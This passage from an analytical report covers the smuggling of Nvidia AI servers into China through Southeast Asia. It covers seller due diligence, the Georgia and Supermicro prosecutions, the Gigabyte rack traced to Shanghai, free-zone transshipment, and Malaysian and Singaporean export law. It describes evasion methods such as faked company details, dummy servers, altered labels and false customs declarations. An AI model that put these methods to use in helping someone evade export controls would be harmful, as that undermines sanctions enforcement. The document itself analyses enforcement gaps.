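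Resellers also operate inside China. A Reuters investigation in April 2024 found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips from local resellers after Washington tightened its rules in November 2023. The chips were in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the rules changed, so some may have been old stock. Diverters use resellers outside Southeast Asia too. The Economist reports that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical firm in Mumbai, exported $322 million worth of technology goods to Russia in 2024, much of it Dell servers containing Nvidia chips.

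The largest alleged diversion began with purchases directly from a server maker. In the case against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, prosecutors put the value of the servers at $2.5 billion, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Server makers check buyers more carefully than street resellers do, but they can supply thousands of machines, and a buyer that has passed their checks can order again.

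The closest case involving sales by Nvidia itself is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating. Reuters describes allegations that its former head, the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang, had a role in diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said she left in August 2025. At least some of its hardware came through server makers. Its Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a unit of Gigabyte, according to shipping records reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a reprint of a Reuters story.

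### What a seller checks before shipping

A careful seller starts by collecting the customer's registration papers, the names of its directors and shareholders, and some account of what it does and why it needs the servers. Since November 2023 the seller has also had to identify the customer's ultimate parent company.

Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, said at a press conference on 30 November 2026 that sales staff do a basic check of each customer and, since early 2026, have also used a database that shows three or four layers of shareholders. US government bodies use the same database. Gigabyte bought it only after shipping the rack to Malaysia. The database can help uncover a Chinese parent company, but it is much less useful when a Malaysian-owned reseller has a customer in Shenzhen, because that customer owns no shares in the reseller.

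The seller then compares names with US government lists, such as the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This is mostly done with software, so the results depend on what staff enter. STR Trade, a trade-law newsletter, reports on an exporter that sent 74 shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a contractor chosen by the exporter's customer. A data-entry error had kept the contractor's name out of the screening system, but BIS still imposed a penalty.

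A list also contains only the names that officials already suspect. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, in late November 2026, so a supplier that screened Megaspeed's name in 2024 or 2025 would have found no match.

The seller then asks the customer to sign an end-user certificate, a statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. Gigabyte requires a written promise not to send the machines on, and rewrites it when the US rules change. The current version mentions the limit of 12 million TPP on computing power for Chinese companies. A certificate can't stop a customer who is willing to lie, but prosecutors can use it against the person who signed it, and the seller can use it to show that it asked. It doesn't bind anyone who later buys the machine from the customer.

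Some sellers visit the customer's site. According to *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海 技嘉：GB300出口符規定*, a second report on the United Daily News site (聯合新聞網), Gigabyte sends engineers to assess where a customer will install its servers. This can expose a buyer that could not use what it has ordered. Critics of the industry have asked how server makers can trust newcomers that order large numbers of racks but may not be able to get enough electricity and water to run them. But a visit only shows where the machines are on that day, and prosecutors in the Liaw case allege that the group staged its warehouses with dummy servers.

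Gigabyte says that it has turned away many customers and that any doubt is enough to stop an order. It has much less control after a sale, because it has no contract with the rack's next buyer and no right to enter that company's premises. A server maker told the United Daily News that following racks after a sale was unrealistic, and that governments, not private companies, should police resale. This position is partly self-interested, since stricter checks than the law requires would reduce sales. Server makers already keep some records on individual machines to honour warranties.

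The rule of November 2026 requires sellers to look at a data centre's customers as well as the data centre itself. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects the seller to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any tenant is ultimately Chinese-owned. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the matter before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. Gigabyte now asks data centres for copies of their rental contracts, which may have the commercial terms blacked out but must show who the final tenant is.

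### Knowledge, wilfulness and the reach of US law

Before November 2026, a sale to Thailand or Malaysia normally needed no licence, so the case against a seller whose servers ended up in China usually depended on what the seller had known. Under US export rules, knowledge includes both certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or, as BIS wrote in a 2004 notice, deliberately avoids learning the facts. According to an article on NYU's compliance blog, US law has applied the same test to bribery through agents since 1988, and the question in practice is what the person really thought was happening.

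Under this test, a seller that notices its Thai buyer taking instructions from a Chinese company cannot ship the goods and later claim ignorance. But a seller has no general duty to investigate its customers' customers when nothing looks wrong, so convincing paperwork protects the seller as well as the diverter.

The U.S. Code reserves criminal penalties for people who act "willfully", which courts generally take to mean that they knew their conduct was unlawful. An individual can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require willfulness, and BIS (2016) says it can therefore bring civil cases in "a much wider variety of circumstances". According to STR Trade, the maximum civil penalty was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

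Companies within reach of US law do pay such sums. In February 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of 252 million dollars on Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegally shipping 126 million dollars' worth of machines to China through a Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods. Penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology totaled nearly 420 million dollars in the twelve months to May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

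Investors also react before any court rules. Supermicro's share price fell from $30.79 to $22.56 in March 2026 after US prosecutors announced two cases that appeared to involve its servers, although they had not charged the company. Gigabyte's shares lost nearly 6 per cent on the morning it explained itself. A server maker also needs Nvidia's goodwill to get chips.

A small reseller in Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok has less to fear. US law applies to it in principle, because the rules cover the goods wherever they go. But BIS will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and prosecutors cannot try its owner until he is arrested and extradited. BIS can cut the company off from American goods, which hurts a reseller that plans to stay in business but has little effect on one set up to fill a few large orders.

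Local law has added little pressure. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July 2025, but The Rakyat Post reported in November 2026 that the government admitted it had no specific law to stop the physical re-export of chips.

### Thai buyers in the Georgia case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China through Thailand. Tommy Shad English ran an IT distribution company in Georgia, Matthew Kelly ran a consultancy in New York State, and Stanley Yi Zheng ran an electronics company in Hong Kong, where he lives. The criminal complaints are only accusations, and all three men are presumed innocent. The U.S. Department of Justice press release *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* says they used the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers.

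According to the complaints, the plan began around May 2023. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Kelly told English that "they" needed more details about his company, its customers and revenue, and compared him with a large American reseller that had a good website and published its results. English answered that he had faked these details weeks earlier.

In October 2023, English, who said he was acting for a Thai company, ordered 750 servers from a Californian computer maker for about 170 million dollars. 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than 20 million dollars in advance. CRN describes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023, apparently for part of the deal, that listed 232 servers for 61,788,560 dollars. It concludes from the model number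 that the seller was probably Supermicro.

The order ran into trouble when English asked the seller, which was preparing a compliance review, to add Zheng and Kelly to the email correspondence. The seller replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that the recipients included nobody from the Thai buyer. In early February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees voiced suspicions, and the seller put the order on hold and returned the money.

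Prosecutors say that in March 2024 Kelly mentioned customers in China in a draft message to recruit partners, and Zheng told him to take that out: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." In April, English tried again with the same seller, this time in the name of a second Thai company. He asked for another 500 servers and signed another certificate, but that order failed too.

Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well", because the men had received no chips from it. Its check did help to stop a very large order, but the signed certificate and the payment had raised no alarm, and the seller became suspicious only when English himself brought a Chinese company into the conversation. A more careful group, with a real office and staff in Bangkok, might have passed the check. Court papers about failed orders also can't show how many others succeeded.

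The case also shows how long it can take to prove intent. BIS received an anonymous tip in early 2024, with screenshots of emails between English and Zheng. Prosecutors filed the complaints only on 20 March 2026, five weeks after officers at Newark airport detained Kelly's phone, which held the group chat. The messages may also help the defence. In one, English asked for written assurance that nothing illegal was going on, because he could not risk losing his partnership with the supplier. Prosecutors point to a July 2023 message from Zheng about the chips' market value in China, which they say shows that all three knew where the servers would go.

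The Justice Department's announcement lists no Thai defendants. American police could reach all three men charged, but not the companies in whose names English allegedly placed the orders.

### The rack in Shanghai

Bloomberg found Gigabyte's rack through financing documents in which a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged AI equipment as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. According to Peoplenews' Taiwanese report *技嘉AI風暴1》輝達AI伺服器從大馬流入中國？*, the equipment list included the rack, a GB300 NVL72, and its serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer.

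Bloomberg published its report on 27 November 2026. By the evening of 29 November, Gigabyte had matched the number to the sample machine and its Malaysian buyer. Gigabyte had dealt with this customer before but still regarded it as new, because the AI business was only about two years old. Vincent Liu said the customer accounted for a single-digit percentage of revenue. Even one per cent of Gigabyte's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about 4 billion Taiwan dollars, or more than 100 million US dollars.

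Gigabyte's statement about its export permit does not name the government that issued it. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) describes the permit as American. An American permit would be unusual for a sale to Malaysia in late 2025. If BIS did issue one, American officials had a chance to review the buyer before the rack was diverted, and the licences that the new rule requires may stop less diversion than Washington hopes. If Taiwan issued the permit, it would not be evidence about US licensing.

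Reporters and the manufacturer used serial numbers to trace the rack to its first buyer within days, without help from Chinese officials. Gigabyte already had the sales record, but had no reason to check it until someone outside the company found the serial number in Shanghai.

The simplest explanation is that the rack is in Shanghai, but the number does not prove it. Vincent Liu made this point himself, and said that Gigabyte would not accuse its customer without evidence. A borrower could list equipment it does not have, but an invented number would be unlikely to match a real rack that had gone to Malaysia, so a borrower without the rack would have needed its papers or a copy of its label. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same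 data centre.

Even then, the number does not show who sent the rack to Shanghai. Gigabyte says that nobody knows the route it took there after the sale. The Malaysian customer may have broken its promise, or it may have sold the rack in good faith to somebody who broke theirs. Lowyat.NET, a Malaysian technology site, notes in *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued earlier that the size and weight of such racks would make them hard to smuggle, but this one left Taiwan openly as declared cargo.

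Tracing also depends on the serial number becoming public. These documents listed the equipment in detail because a lender wants to be able to identify its collateral. A Chinese company that buys a server with its own money has no reason to publish the serial number, and in the Liaw case intermediaries allegedly changed the labels.

On the day of Gigabyte's press conference, Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani urged Nvidia to share its customer-check records. He has also asked Washington for the importers' names. With Nvidia's records, his officials would know whom to question first, but a buyer that has already resold its servers might be able to give them only another company's name.

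## Free zones, airports and transshipment

Malaysian officials cannot say who imports Nvidia's chips, partly because importers don't need a permit. The trade ministry confirmed on 13 November 2026 that a permit is required only to send advanced US chips out of the country, not to bring them in, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti: Companies linked to Nvidia scandal not in the clear*. A server that only changes planes in Kuala Lumpur leaves even less of a record, because it lands in a free zone and may be gone the next day.

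### Free zones in Malaysian and Singaporean law

Malaysia's finance minister can declare any part of the country a free zone under the Free Zones Act 1990. Free industrial zones are for factories, while free commercial zones, nearly all of them at ports and airports, are for trade and logistics. The Royal Malaysian Customs Department's *GST Specific Guide Free Commercial Zone* (2016) says companies in the commercial zones may trade wholesale, split up large consignments, and grade, relabel and repack goods. The department's earlier *Guide on Free Commercial Zone* (2014) describes business in these zones as carried out "with minimal customs control".

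Malaysian law still applies inside free zones. CCS & Co, a Malaysian advisory firm, explains that customs law treats a free zone as outside the main customs area, so goods there are exempt from customs and excise duty. But bringing goods into a zone still counts as importing them into Malaysia, and several parts of the Customs Act apply there, including the section that lets the government prohibit particular imports and exports. An export ban would therefore cover a server in a zone, even though the server is exempt from duty. The *Free Zones (Amendment) Act 2020* gives customs officers the powers of an officer in charge of a police station and lets them seal seized goods that are too large to move.

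Singapore's *Free Trade Zones Act 1966* is similar but older. It allows companies to store, sell, repack, assemble, sort and manufacture goods in a zone. Dutiable goods fall under the Customs Act once they leave the zone for the rest of Singapore. The country has ten such zones.

Neither country charges duty on servers, so a free zone saves less tax on them than on cigarettes or whisky. Singapore does charge a 9 per cent goods and services tax on imports, which comes to 36,000 dollars on a 400,000-dollar server. A trader who re-exports the server through a free zone avoids paying that sum and then claiming it back. For most users, the zone saves time and paperwork.

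### A consignment in transit

Suppose a dozen AI servers fly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur's main airport and are due to continue to another Asian city on a second aircraft. Strictly speaking, this is transshipment, because goods in transit stay on the same aircraft. Malaysian officials use both "transit" and "transshipment" for such cargo, and the country's permit rule covers both.

When cargo arrives at Kuala Lumpur International Airport, customs receives the airline's manifest, a list drawn from the air waybills, which are the transport documents for each consignment. The manifest gives the number of packages, their weight, a short description and the names of a sender and a recipient, who may be only a shipping agent. It does not show which chips are inside. In July 2024, customs officers there found 196 kilograms of edible bird's nests that had come from a neighbouring country without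 an import permit. Malay Mail's *Customs seize 196kg of smuggled bird’s nests valued at RM1.57m at KLIA* (2024) reports that the smugglers had declared them as transshipment cargo and named a shipping agent as recipient.

Next, someone, usually a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport and paperwork for other people's goods), has to declare the cargo to customs. No duty is due, and the authorities mainly need to know that what came in goes out again. The declaration gives the next destination but not the end user. The Malaysian trade ministry (MITI) has a separate form that covers the end user. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters of advanced AI chips to submit this form 30 days in advance. It covers the chip model, the quantity, the end user's name and address, whether the end user is military, the final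 destination and the air waybill number. The form would give officials most of what they need if every exporter filed it honestly.

The servers then wait in a warehouse inside the zone. Customs officers are allowed to enter and open the boxes, and the warehouse operator should know what it is holding, but ownership is harder for customs to track. Singapore's act expressly allows companies to sell goods inside a zone, and Malaysia allows wholesale trade in its zones, so the servers can change owners before they leave. The ministry's guideline lists as warning signs goods sent to a free zone "with unclear onward destinations" and large orders from unknown or newly established companies.

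Forwarders in free zones routinely repack goods, combining small consignments to fill a pallet and splitting large ones between flights. Afterwards the packages may no longer match the incoming papers in number or weight, so officers tracing a single server have to compare two sets of documents, which different companies may have prepared.

When the servers leave, they travel on a new air waybill that begins in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysian officers see the next airport, which may not be the last. Customs officers at that airport see goods arriving from Malaysia. US officials do not see these documents unless Malaysia shares them. If the servers were built in Taiwan, there may be no American export filing either.

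An ordinary transshipment through the zone does not erase a shipment's origin, because the manifest of the incoming flight still exists and investigators can find it later if they know which flight to look for. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) therefore goes too far when it compares the zone to a laundering step that strips a shipment of its origin.

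### Why servers travel by air

Descriptions of Southeast Asia as a smuggling route often start with its large container ports. Singapore handled just over 41 million standard containers in 2024, Port Klang near Kuala Lumpur between 14 and 15 million, and Tanjung Pelepas in Johor about 12 million. The great majority of containers in Singapore and Tanjung Pelepas arrive on one ship and leave on another. Port Klang's share is lower because it also serves the industrial area around the capital. Chee Hong Tat's *Second Reading Speech by Senior Minister of State for Finance* (2023), which introduced a reform of Singapore's free zones, called Singapore's port the world's largest transshipment hub.

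AI servers mostly travel by air rather than by sea. Nvidia's own server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and such machines sell for roughly 400,000 dollars. At ten dollars a kilogram, a high price for a flight within Asia, air freight would add 1,300 dollars, or a third of one per cent. A buyer who borrows at 8 per cent pays about 90 dollars a day in interest on such a machine, so the interest over two weeks at sea would nearly equal the price of the flight. The lost income would be larger, because the server could earn almost 400 dollars a day if each chip rents for two dollars an hour.

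The weights are also tiny by air cargo standards. Singapore's Changi airport handled about two million tonnes in 2024, and Kuala Lumpur's main airport handled less than half that. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached a monthly record of 2.74 billion dollars in April 2025. If all of those exports had been servers like these, they would have weighed less than 1,000 tonnes, or about ten full loads for a large freighter.

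A few cargo areas at major airports matter more to the diversion of AI hardware than the size of the region's seaports, which explains little about it. These areas have frequent flights to Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and forwarders who handle electronics every day. Customs has far fewer buildings to watch at an airport than at a port with millions of containers, but less time to act, since air cargo can leave within hours. Anyone who complies with the ministry's 30-day notice period will hold the servers for far longer than the flights take.

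Some hardware also crosses by land. Trucks travel between Singapore and Johor in an hour or two, and Malaysia has investigated how servers bound for Singapore ended up on its side of the border. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that some Nvidia chips had come in through neighbouring countries. Malaysiakini's Chinese edition reports that his officials had checked with customs and still did not know where they had been rerouted from.

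### The 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs made both of its known 2026 seizures of AI servers in the airport's free zone.

| | First seizure | Second seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 June | 15 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Estimated value | RM52.9 million | RM49.5 million |
| Average per server | About RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Declared as | Computer components | Electronic components |
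| Announced | 26 June | 28 October |

In the June case, officers from the airport's enforcement division inspected a warehouse in the zone. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the servers had arrived by air and that the papers listed Malaysia as a transit point. Customs called in the freight forwarding company to help with the investigation. In October, customs made a similar seizure at a free-zone warehouse and questioned a Malaysian firm that had facilitated the shipment. There had been no arrests by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

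The June and October servers were probably different kinds of machine. Each June server was worth less than half as much as each October one, which suggests fewer chips per server or an older or weaker model. The June figure includes duties and taxes, according to The Next Web. Customs did not name the chips' manufacturer in June, or say in either case whether the final destination was China. China is the obvious guess, because few other buyers in Asia need to hide such a purchase.

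The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that customs has linked at least five cases to the suspected syndicate, with seizures worth more than RM100 million. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that all five took place in 2026. The two known seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so either the other three were very small or the RM100 million figure is only a minimum.

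Customs said the syndicate used Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the way to the next destination. This makes sense if the country where the flight began would have stopped or questioned a direct shipment to the real customer. A flight from there to Malaysia would have looked ordinary.

The public accounts do not explain whether officers inspected those warehouses because of a tip, a suspicious weight or a routine check, which makes it hard to judge how likely they are to catch the next consignment. Inspections also depend on honest officers. In a case that nobody has linked to AI servers, Malaysia's anti-corruption commission arrested 14 people, six of them customs officers, in January 2025 over vape smuggling at the airport's cargo centre. According to Malay Mail's *MACC nabs 14, including customs officers, in RM8m vape smuggling bust* (2025), investigators suspected officers of taking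 thousands of ringgit for each container they let bypass the scanners.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Customs opened the June case under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Malaysia passed the act after nuclear smuggling embarrassed the country, and that origin still limits how well the law fits AI chips.

In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port. It was carrying parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts at a factory outside Kuala Lumpur, and they had gone first to Dubai. The customer was the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Malaysia, had arranged the contract. Malaysian police reported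 in February 2004 that the company had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time, and the authorities detained Tahir under the Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial.

In April 2004, partly because of the Khan affair, the UN Security Council passed resolution 1540, which obliges all states to control goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. Six years later, the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) set out controls on the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of strategic items, including arms, and on other activities that could help develop such weapons. Section 12 of the resulting act is a catch-all that covers goods not on the official list if they are meant for a "restricted activity".

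The ministry used this section to control AI chips in July 2025. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) copies the US performance thresholds and covers computers that contain such chips. Senders must give notice only if they know of or suspect a restricted activity, which the directive defines as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do.

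Malaysia's notice requirement for advanced AI chips appears to leave out most of the trade that worries Washington, such as a Chinese internet company's purchase of servers to train a chatbot. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), from the Kuala Lumpur law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, concludes that a plain reading requires no notice without a suspected link to weapons such as nuclear arms. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* leaves open how closely the ministry will examine exports to Chinese technology companies.

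The ministry has described its rule more broadly. According to the launch announcement quoted in Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025), all exports, transshipments and transit of high-performance US chips now needed a permit. Under the guideline for industry, exporters should file the form whenever a product meets the thresholds, and officials then decide whether a permit is needed. The World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records that Malaysia notified it of the measure in July 2026 as a licensing requirement for exporting advanced AI chips, citing security exceptions and resolution 1540. Customs officials likewise said that the servers seized at the airport needed a permit, without mentioning weapons.

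If prosecutors take the airport cases to court, the judges may have to choose between these readings. The text of the directive supports the defence. The prosecution could cite the second half of the definition, under which dealing with anyone involved in weapons of mass destruction is enough, since some Chinese buyers of computing power have ties to the military. It would then need evidence about the buyer, who may be the hardest person to identify. A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. An unintentional breach can bring five years in prison.

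Prosecutors could more easily bring a charge of giving customs false information, which the ministry's November statement described as a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. The 72 AI servers were falsely described as "computer components", and the charge does not depend on what they were for. It would not apply to a diverter who described the goods truthfully.

For exporters who do apply, the permit rule brings in US law indirectly. The ministry says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but an application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin. The United States rarely grants one for the strongest chips when the buyer is Chinese, so an honest exporter would probably fail to get a Malaysian permit for such a sale.

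### What the trade minister said

The Rakyat Post's article on the rack found in Shanghai quotes no minister to support its claim that the government admitted having no specific law against physical re-export. On 1 December 2026, the day the article appeared, Johari made a narrower complaint to parliament about missing records of importers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. Malaysia could have started collecting those records itself.

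The claim may come from his remarks on 12 November about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that he could not see which law to use if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres. He was right, because Malaysia does not restrict such purchases, but that remark concerns chips that stay in the country. Lowyat.NET's *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* reports that he said the government was examining whether existing laws could deal with re-exports. He also said some companies had rented data-centre space, imported chips and sent them abroad unused.

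Johari's colleague Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, sounded more certain. He said that Malaysia already had controls under the Strategic Trade Act and the 2025 rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). In February 2025, WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025) reported a similar assurance from Johari's predecessor, that the act governed the transit and transshipment of semiconductors. Five months later, the ministry issued the directive "to close regulatory gaps".

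Malaysia restricts re-exports through a permit requirement. Its wording may not cover ordinary commercial diversion, but officials enforce it as if it did. The law is even harder to apply to shipments that left before July 2025, because the directive did not yet exist and the chips were not on the strategic list.

Re-exports are also hard to prove. On 18 November Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, and that investigators would need to examine manifests and declarations. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." But manifests are weak evidence in cases like those at the airport, where the paperwork did not mention servers, so a search of the records for exported AI servers would have missed both consignments.

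Malaysia has a strong economic reason to cooperate anyway. Johari told parliament that the country could lose access to the US market, which bought RM233 billion of its exports in 2025. Malaysia's trade agreement with Washington also has an article on aligning with US export controls. Opposition politicians have asked whether this will force Malaysia to act against China, its largest trading partner.

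### What Singapore enforces

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 covers transshipment and transit as well as exports. Its list of controlled goods follows international agreements on weapons and dual-use items. The US set its chip thresholds unilaterally, and Singapore's government has said it does not enforce such controls, though it will prosecute fraud and breaches of Singaporean law.

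In practice, Singapore's police have used fraud law. Outlook India reports that they have charged four people and four companies over servers bought from suppliers including Dell and Super Micro. The accused allegedly told the suppliers that the end users would be firms in Singapore. The offence is deceiving the supplier, so the servers' actual destination matters mainly as evidence of the deception. This lets Singapore act on many diversion cases without adopting American rules, but it would have no such case against a company that told its supplier the truth or was never asked.

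Fraud investigators also need information from the seller, who is often in the United States. On 12 November 2026, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from US authorities in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports this and the Malaysian prime minister's statement that neither Singapore nor the United States had sent his government a formal request. Malaysian officials had also complained of limited help from Washington.

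Singapore has tightened its free zones since 2023 for reasons that had little to do with chips. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore's Proposed Amendments to Free Trade Zones Act* lists the government's concerns as weapons proliferation, environmental crime and money laundering through trade. Zone operators have needed a licence since March 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Implementation of Revised Free Trade Zones Regime from 1 March 2024*. Since September 2024, cargo handlers and shipping agents have also had to supply more detailed data, including on transshipped goods, according to *Singapore Customs Advance Manifest Regulations*, a notice from the container line ONE. These data make consignments easier to trace, but the people moving the cargo still supply them.

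Research on counterfeit goods supports the view that free zones attract illicit trade. In 2018 the OECD and the European Union's intellectual property office used customs seizure data to estimate that each additional free zone was associated with an average rise of 5.9 per cent in the value of a country's counterfeit exports. This correlation does not show how much free zones contribute to chip diversion, partly because counterfeiters also use the zones to assemble and label products, which server diverters rarely need to do. But it does suggest that easy handling and light checks attract illicit trade outside Southeast Asia too.

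### Earlier US goods sent on to Iran

American officials worried about this kind of route long before anyone smuggled AI chips. In 2007 and 2008, a group of traders bought 6,000 radio modules from a Minnesota company, telling it the modules were for a telecommunications project in Singapore. The modules went on to Iran in five shipments. Coalition forces in Iraq later found more than a dozen of them in unexploded roadside bombs, used as remote triggers.

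US prosecutors charged several Singaporeans, including the businessman Lim Yong Nam. A Singapore court released him in 2012, ruling that he could not be extradited because the conduct in the American charge was not an offence under Singaporean law. Indonesia arrested him when he travelled to Batam two years later, and extradited him in 2016. He pleaded guilty in the United States that December. The case had the main elements of the later server cases, which were a plausible customer in Singapore, a false end use and a local legal system that did not treat a breach of US export rules as a crime.

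In February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to deal with such routes by country, applying stricter licence requirements to a new group of "destinations of diversion concern". It did not name the countries. The United Arab Emirates, then the best-known route to Iran, passed its first export control law that August, and the bureau never adopted the group. Malaysia passed its own act in 2010. If the bureau had created the group and included Malaysia and Singapore, sellers might have needed licences to ship AI servers to both countries from the start of the chip controls. It took that step only in November 2026.

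## Front companies, brokers and freight forwarders

Diverters of AI servers need middlemen, just as the traders who sent radio modules to Iran in 2007 needed a customer in Singapore who looked genuine. Someone has to find a buyer in China, order the hardware abroad, move it through a third country and hand it over in Shenzhen or Shanghai, and the end user rarely does all this itself. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that dealers and brokers handle about 82 per cent of the chips smuggled into China, with a plausible range of 57 to 96 per cent. The range is wide because reporters can find dealers who advertise far more easily than companies that quietly arrange their own imports.

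### Who does the work

A broker connects a Chinese customer who wants servers with a company abroad that can order them, and may never own the goods. In the $120 million sale of 300 servers to a Chinese appliance company, the broker called himself William. Epoch AI notes that the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see the equipment properly installed. A broker on a deal of that size therefore also has to consider where the servers will appear to be installed. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors called the contractor Ting-Wei Sun a "fixer" as well as a broker, and he has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

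A front company provides the company name that an order requires. Some fronts have no other business. Others are working resellers with a website, a bank history and real customers, so a seller has less reason to question them. The person who signs for the front usually signs the end-user certificate too.

A freight forwarder then moves the goods. Forwarders handle shipments for many customers, so transport documents often list them as the recipient of goods that belong to somebody else. A forwarder can do this without knowing who will use the goods, so its involvement in a smuggling case doesn't show that it knowingly took part. But BIS tells exporters to be suspicious when a customer lists a forwarder as the final destination.

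Distributors in China can sell the hardware to its users openly because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls. According to Financial Times reporting summarised by Lee and Li in DIGITIMES, Chinese vendors began promoting servers with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, on TikTok and the social network RedNote in May 2025. The vendors offered testing and after-sales service, which matters to customers who cannot easily send a broken server back to Nvidia. A New York Times reporter found in 2024 that nearly 100 stores claimed to sell controlled chips, and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

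Public institutions buy from such dealers too. C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade through public records, searched Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought. Many of the chips were single lines in large mixed orders, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often sold them. For example, a state telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100 chips, the generation before the H100, to a subsidiary of the Tsinghua Unigroup conglomerate. The subsidiary was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

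In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) used more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records to trace 374 companies and institutions behind these purchases. They include army units, defence universities, shell companies and commercial intermediaries.

The risky work therefore takes place outside China, between the order and the last flight. Three American prosecutions show this work in more detail, and in each, one person or company did several of these jobs at once.

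### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Lui is presumed innocent.

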